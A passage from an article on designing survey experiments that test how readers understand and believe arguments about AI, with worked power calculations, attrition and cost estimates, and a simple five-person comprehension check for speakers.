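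The same experiment could test the effect of the speaker. For each text, half of the readers could see it under a company leader's name and half under an independent professor's. Both should have agreed to sign it, so that the researchers don't have to invent an endorsement. If the old result holds for AI, the name will affect how many people believe the text but make little difference to how well they understand it.

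### How many people it would take

The number of participants needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Researchers usually express that difference as *d*, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect. If scores on a ten-question test had a standard deviation of two questions, a small effect would be a difference of 0.4 questions.

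For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5% risk of seeing one where there is none, the number needed in each group is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

With *d* = 0.2, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392, or 393 without rounding. If a quarter of the participants don't come back after four weeks, the researchers have to recruit 393 / 0.75 = 524 people for each group.

| Effect (*d*) | Needed in each group at the end | To recruit if a quarter drop out |
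|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 44 | 59 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 524 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,094 |

The AI Impacts poll had about 45 readers for each argument, so it could reliably detect only differences of around 0.6 between two arguments, and few texts differ by that much. Three groups of 524 make 1,572 people. Wilson paid about $1.57 for each participant he recruited online. At that rate, both rounds of the survey would cost about $4,300, although a ten-minute survey would cost several times as much as his three-minute one. Most organisations that campaign on AI could still afford that.

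Finding out whether a speaker works better with liberals than with conservatives is harder, because the researchers would be comparing two differences, each with its own error. Detecting a gap of 0.2 between those differences takes about 785 people in each of four groups, or 3,140 in total, four times as many as a simple comparison of two speakers.

A speaker with a talk next week can test it much more simply by trying it on five people and asking each of them to explain it back. If 30% of the eventual audience would misunderstand the talk, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the five will. If someone says "so AI will be smarter than everyone by next year," the speaker can find the sentence that gave that impression and rewrite it.
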